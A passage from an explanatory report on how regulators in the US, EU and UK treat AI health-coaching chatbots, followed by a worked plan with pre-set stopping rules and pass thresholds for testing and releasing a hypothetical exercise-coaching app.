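The FDA's test for low risk suits hardware better than conversation. A product doesn't count as low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could be dangerous without specific controls. None of the FDA's examples of products that are too risky involves wrong advice. The agency acknowledges that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. It also doesn't intend to check, after release, whether makers of these products follow the device rules on reporting injuries.

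Developers can't avoid the medical device rules through wording alone, because the FDA also considers a product's advertising, interface and functions. Guidance on medical treatment, such as changing a dose, takes a product outside the wellness policy. But this limit is hard to apply to an LLM, because nobody can list everything it might write. For example, an app for better sleep may still answer a question about medication.

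The guidance is also unclear in places. It allows the claim about living well with high blood pressure, but elsewhere disqualifies products that refer to specific diseases. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns that ambiguities may make the policy hard to apply.

The policy may even discourage useful warnings. When a wellness product's readings are unusual, it is allowed to suggest that seeing a professional may help, but not to name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A developer following the policy might therefore hesitate to have the product tell Ruth that her broken sleep could be a sign of sleep apnoea.

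Companies already sell health features on these terms. Google's Blood Pressure Trends produces a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) points out that its small print describes it as "intended for general wellness and informational purposes only". MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that Dexcom had added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said this did not require a submission to the FDA before release.

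### Stronger evidence for medical chatbots

The FDA's outside advisers want much stronger evidence when a chatbot is meant to treat a disease. In November 2025, they considered a hypothetical LLM therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted trials that excluded few people and used a stronger comparison than a waiting list. They said the trials should measure daily functioning as well as symptoms and count the dangers the system misses, and that testing should begin under clinicians' supervision.

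The advisers thought that letting people use the AI therapist without a prescription would be riskier. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that they agreed that long, high-quality trials by independent investigators are important. Therabot's trial would not meet this standard, because its developers ran it, compared Therabot with a waiting list, and followed people for only eight weeks.

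The meeting did not focus on general chatbots, which most people use. Some speakers also disagreed about the line between wellness and medicine. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, called it flawed because vulnerable users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company behind a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that such products can remain low-risk under the current rules. Hull's view is plausible for most conversations, but the exceptions that concern Zuckerman matter most for safety.

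The FDA has no policy specific to generative AI yet. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments but doesn't change any rules. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how strongly the software directs people to act and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be.

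A more detailed account comes from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under the proposal, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as mere information. The FDA would also consider how a long conversation can drift from information to instructions, and would count sending everyone to an emergency department as a harm. After such tests, developers would confirm the results with one or more of five methods:

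- testing the system on past patients' data
- running it alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- following patients in a new study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a new patient study for every product. This approach is better than relying on labels because it takes into account the advice people receive. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, so the FDA might never assess a wellness coach this way.

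Formal rules could take months or years, according to Covington. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which an LLM handles the conversation but decisions follow a fixed protocol.

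### The European Union and the United Kingdom

A product's stated purpose also matters under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software for lifestyle and well-being isn't a medical device, but software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is, and an independent body generally has to assess it before its makers can sell it.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A coaching app that avoids medical claims may never have to meet these duties.

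In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In a call for evidence with 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't represent the public.

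In September 2026, a commission led by doctors recommended introducing new AI models in stages through "L-plate" authorisations, named after the signs on learner drivers' cars (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). It also recommended continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026), but that doesn't by itself change the law.

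### Should a trial come before release?

The best argument for releasing a health coach before a trial is that people already ask general chatbots about their health. A coach with clinical instructions and safety filters may be safer than those chatbots, so delaying its release could leave people with a worse tool. Innolitics adds that a trial tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. It prefers less evidence before release and more monitoring afterwards, which can reveal problems that no trial would predict.

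The FDA is considering this trade-off. Its TEMPO pilot programme already lets some companies collect real-world data before getting authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Businesses also worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients.

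Opponents doubt that monitoring will protect people. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Abrams feared that companies would use FDA authorisation as a shield against people they had harmed. Zuckerman questioned whether an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing. Monitoring also provides weak evidence about harm because many users never notice or report it. People may trust a dedicated health coach more than a general chatbot, which would make them more likely to follow its mistaken advice.

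Much of the dispute depends on what the new coach would replace. Suppose a general chatbot causes one serious harm in 5,000 conversations, and the coach causes one in 10,000. If a million conversations move from the chatbot to the coach, serious harms fall from 200 to 100. But if the coach's million users would otherwise have asked nobody and come to no harm, it adds 100 serious harms. Ignoring the coach's benefits, it reduces harm in this example only if more than half of its conversations replace chatbot conversations. Developers could ask new users what they would otherwise have done, though the answers would be imperfect.

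Developers can sometimes run a trial during the release. If they can admit only 1,000 people a month, they can choose them by lottery and compare them with the people still waiting, who keep using chatbots, web searches and doctors. The people waiting know that they have missed out, which could affect the results, but the trial costs little and compares the system with what people would otherwise use.

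This approach suits low-risk advice, but it is much harder to justify for people who could be seriously injured by a single mistake. The fact that they may already be taking risks with ChatGPT is a poor reason to offer them another untested product.

### When the model changes

A trial can take months, and developers may change the model behind an app before the results appear. They would rarely have useful evidence about their current product if results from earlier versions never applied to it. But if they assume that all the results still apply, they could release a system that behaves very differently from the one they tested. This happened with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, after a company added generative AI to it following the trial.

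Some evidence from testing an app with an older model can reasonably be applied to a newer one, since the app's instructions, safety filters and screens may stay the same and newer models often do better on medical tests. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, told the FDA's advisers that developers should test their systems continually while the agency audits the process. The FDA already lets device makers agree with it in advance on certain future changes and how they will test them.

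At the same meeting, Zuckerman called it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. An update can introduce new dangers even when the average result stays about the same. Suppose the old version of Ruth's app gives dangerous advice in six of 300 test cases, and the new version also fails in six. Both fail 2% of the time, but the new version may fail in six cases that the old one handled safely. The makers need to compare the versions case by case and investigate every new failure.

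Many apps run on another company's model, which that company can update, possibly without the app's developer knowing. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The agency also wants device makers to evaluate the finished product, so good results for the model alone wouldn't be enough.

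Innolitics has proposed repeating a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. This could reveal a sudden fault, but only one that the test covers. If developers keep adjusting an app until it passes the same cases, the results will become less informative about how it handles other cases. They should set some cases aside and regularly add new ones.

Findings about users' needs and misunderstandings are the most likely to still apply to a new version of the system. Rates of dangerous errors become outdated fastest because they depend directly on the model. A trial of an earlier version can still support the general coaching approach, as long as the new version coaches in much the same way and passes the same safety tests.

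### Conflicts of interest and independent testing

Developers carried out many of the studies of AI health coaching and often have a financial interest in the results. Google's framework has 33 authors, 31 of whom work for Google and may own shares in its parent company. Their work can still be sound, since developers know their systems well and Google's researchers have published unflattering results, including the potential harm that physicians saw in the company's health summaries. Innolitics also has an interest in the debate, because it sells help with testing and FDA submissions.

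A conflict of interest can affect a study even if nobody falsifies data. Developers who test their own systems choose the comparison, the cases, the questions and often which results to publish. In Google's test of its specialised coach, for example, nobody rated whether the coach should have told people to see a doctor. An independent team might also have left that question out, but it would have had less reason to avoid one that could delay the product.

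Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Developers can reduce its effects by publishing their questions and pass marks before a study begins, then reporting every result. Innolitics says that the FDA's paper also calls for judges of test answers, including LLMs, to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The main LLM judge in the study of Google's coaching plans would not have qualified, because the same model had written the plans.

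Outsiders also need access to the systems. Two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, urged the FDA to make developers give researchers, clinicians and patients a technical connection for running their own tests, including simulated crises. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also call for ways to validate systems independently. But a tester whom the developer pays and can replace isn't fully independent. Kellie Owens of New York University told MedTech Dive that academic hospitals often examine AI tools before using them. People who download a coaching app usually have nobody to check it for them.

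Reporting guidelines can make missing information easier to spot. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies of AI systems that support clinical decisions in real care. Researchers who follow it describe the users, the setting, how people used the system, and any errors or harm. CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it report details such as the model version, the prompts, the date of the test and how they judged the answers. Neither guideline sets a safety standard, so a fully reported study can still be too small to justify a release.

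### The decision for Ruth's app

Suppose the five clinicians saw no danger in any of the 50 plans and found nearly all of them acceptable. Ten of the plans were for people who take medicine regularly. Of the 20 people who tried the app, 18 liked it. Seventeen could explain their plan, but the other three couldn't say when they should stop exercising.

| Claim | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
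|---|---|---|
| The advice is accurate | Clinicians found no dangerous mistakes in 50 plans | A check of the plans against the watch data |
| Experts find it acceptable | These clinicians accepted nearly all of the plans | Other experts and follow-up conversations |
| Users like it | 18 of 20 liked it for an hour | Whether people like it after several weeks |
| Users understand it | 17 of 20 understood their plan | A fix for the stopping advice, tested on new people |
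| Users act on it well | Nothing | What people do at home |
| Health improves without undue harm | Nothing | A comparison group and follow-up |

Clinicians found no dangers in 50 plans, but the true share of dangerous plans could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. For people who take regular medicine, it could be as high as 26%, because the clinicians saw only ten of their plans. The share of users who don't know when to stop exercising could plausibly be from 3% to 38%, but the makers don't need a more precise figure before they rewrite that part of the plan.

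The evidence justifies only a supervised release to low-risk adults, after the app's makers fix and retest the stopping advice. These adults would have no long-term illness, take no regular medicine, not be pregnant and never have had an eating disorder. Ruth would have to wait because she takes a blood-pressure tablet. US rules would probably let the makers release the app to everyone immediately if they call it a wellness product.

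#### Low-risk users

The makers could start with 350 low-risk adults. The app would ask about illnesses and medicines when people join, and stop giving exercise advice if somebody later mentions a condition that puts them at higher risk. During each person's first week, clinicians would read everything the app sends them within a day, and phone anyone who received dangerous advice. At 15 minutes per person, this would take about 90 hours. The makers would also contact everyone after 12 weeks, including those who had stopped using the app.

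Giving an app a second chance to pass can make a release rule too lenient. Suppose the makers decide that, at this stage, no more than 1% of users should receive seriously dangerous advice in their first week. They test the app with 300 people and continue if there are no cases. If there is one case, they add 175 people and continue if there are no more cases. The upper limit on the true rate is about 1% for either no cases in 300 people or one case in 475. But under this rule, an app with a true rate of 1% would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

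The makers can correct this by starting with 350 people and adding 165 if there is exactly one case. An app with a true rate of 1% can then pass in two ways, with no cases among the first 350, or with one case among them and none among the next 165:

chance of passing = 0.99^350 + (350 × 0.01 × 0.99^349) × 0.99^165

This comes to about 0.03 + 0.02, or 5%. A much safer app, with a true rate of 0.1%, would pass 91% of the time. The makers have to choose the rule in advance. Otherwise they could keep adding people until the result looked good, which would give an unsafe app many more chances to pass.

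A limit of 1% is too high for a wide release. Researchers would need about ten times as many people to lower it to 0.1%. They should also compare the app with a leaflet or people's usual sources of advice before claiming that it improves health.

#### High-risk users

For people like Ruth, the makers should test the app on written cases before real users try it. They could use 300 cases involving medicines, pregnancy, kidney disease, eating disorders and urgent symptoms, along with harmless cases that look similar. If the app passes, 30 volunteers could use it with a clinician approving every message before it is sent. The makers would count how often the clinician had to change a message.

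The next step would be a randomised trial comparing the system with a leaflet and a session with a nurse. Researchers would measure blood pressure and ask both groups about injuries, hospital visits and changes to their medicines. Even a successful trial would be too small to rule out rare harms, so the makers would need to keep clinicians involved and expand access slowly.

#### Stopping rules

The makers could agree on these rules before anyone uses the app:

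| What happens | Low-risk release | High-risk pilot or trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | Pause after two cases in the first 350 people, or one more among the 165 added after a single case | Pause after any case that reaches a user |
| Serious injury or hospital admission | Pause unless an independent clinician can rule out a link | Pause unless an independent clinician can rule out a link |
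| Someone changes a prescribed medicine because of the app | Pause and find out why the app accepted or kept this person | Pause and contact the person's doctor, with permission |
| The model changes | Repeat the safety tests before anyone uses the new version | Keep the old version, or stop and test the new one |
| No useful benefit | Drop the claim that the app improves health | Don't release it to high-risk users |

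An independent clinician should have the power to order a pause, because the makers lose money when the app is offline. If the makers then change the app to fix a dangerous fault, they should test the fix and restart the count from zero.
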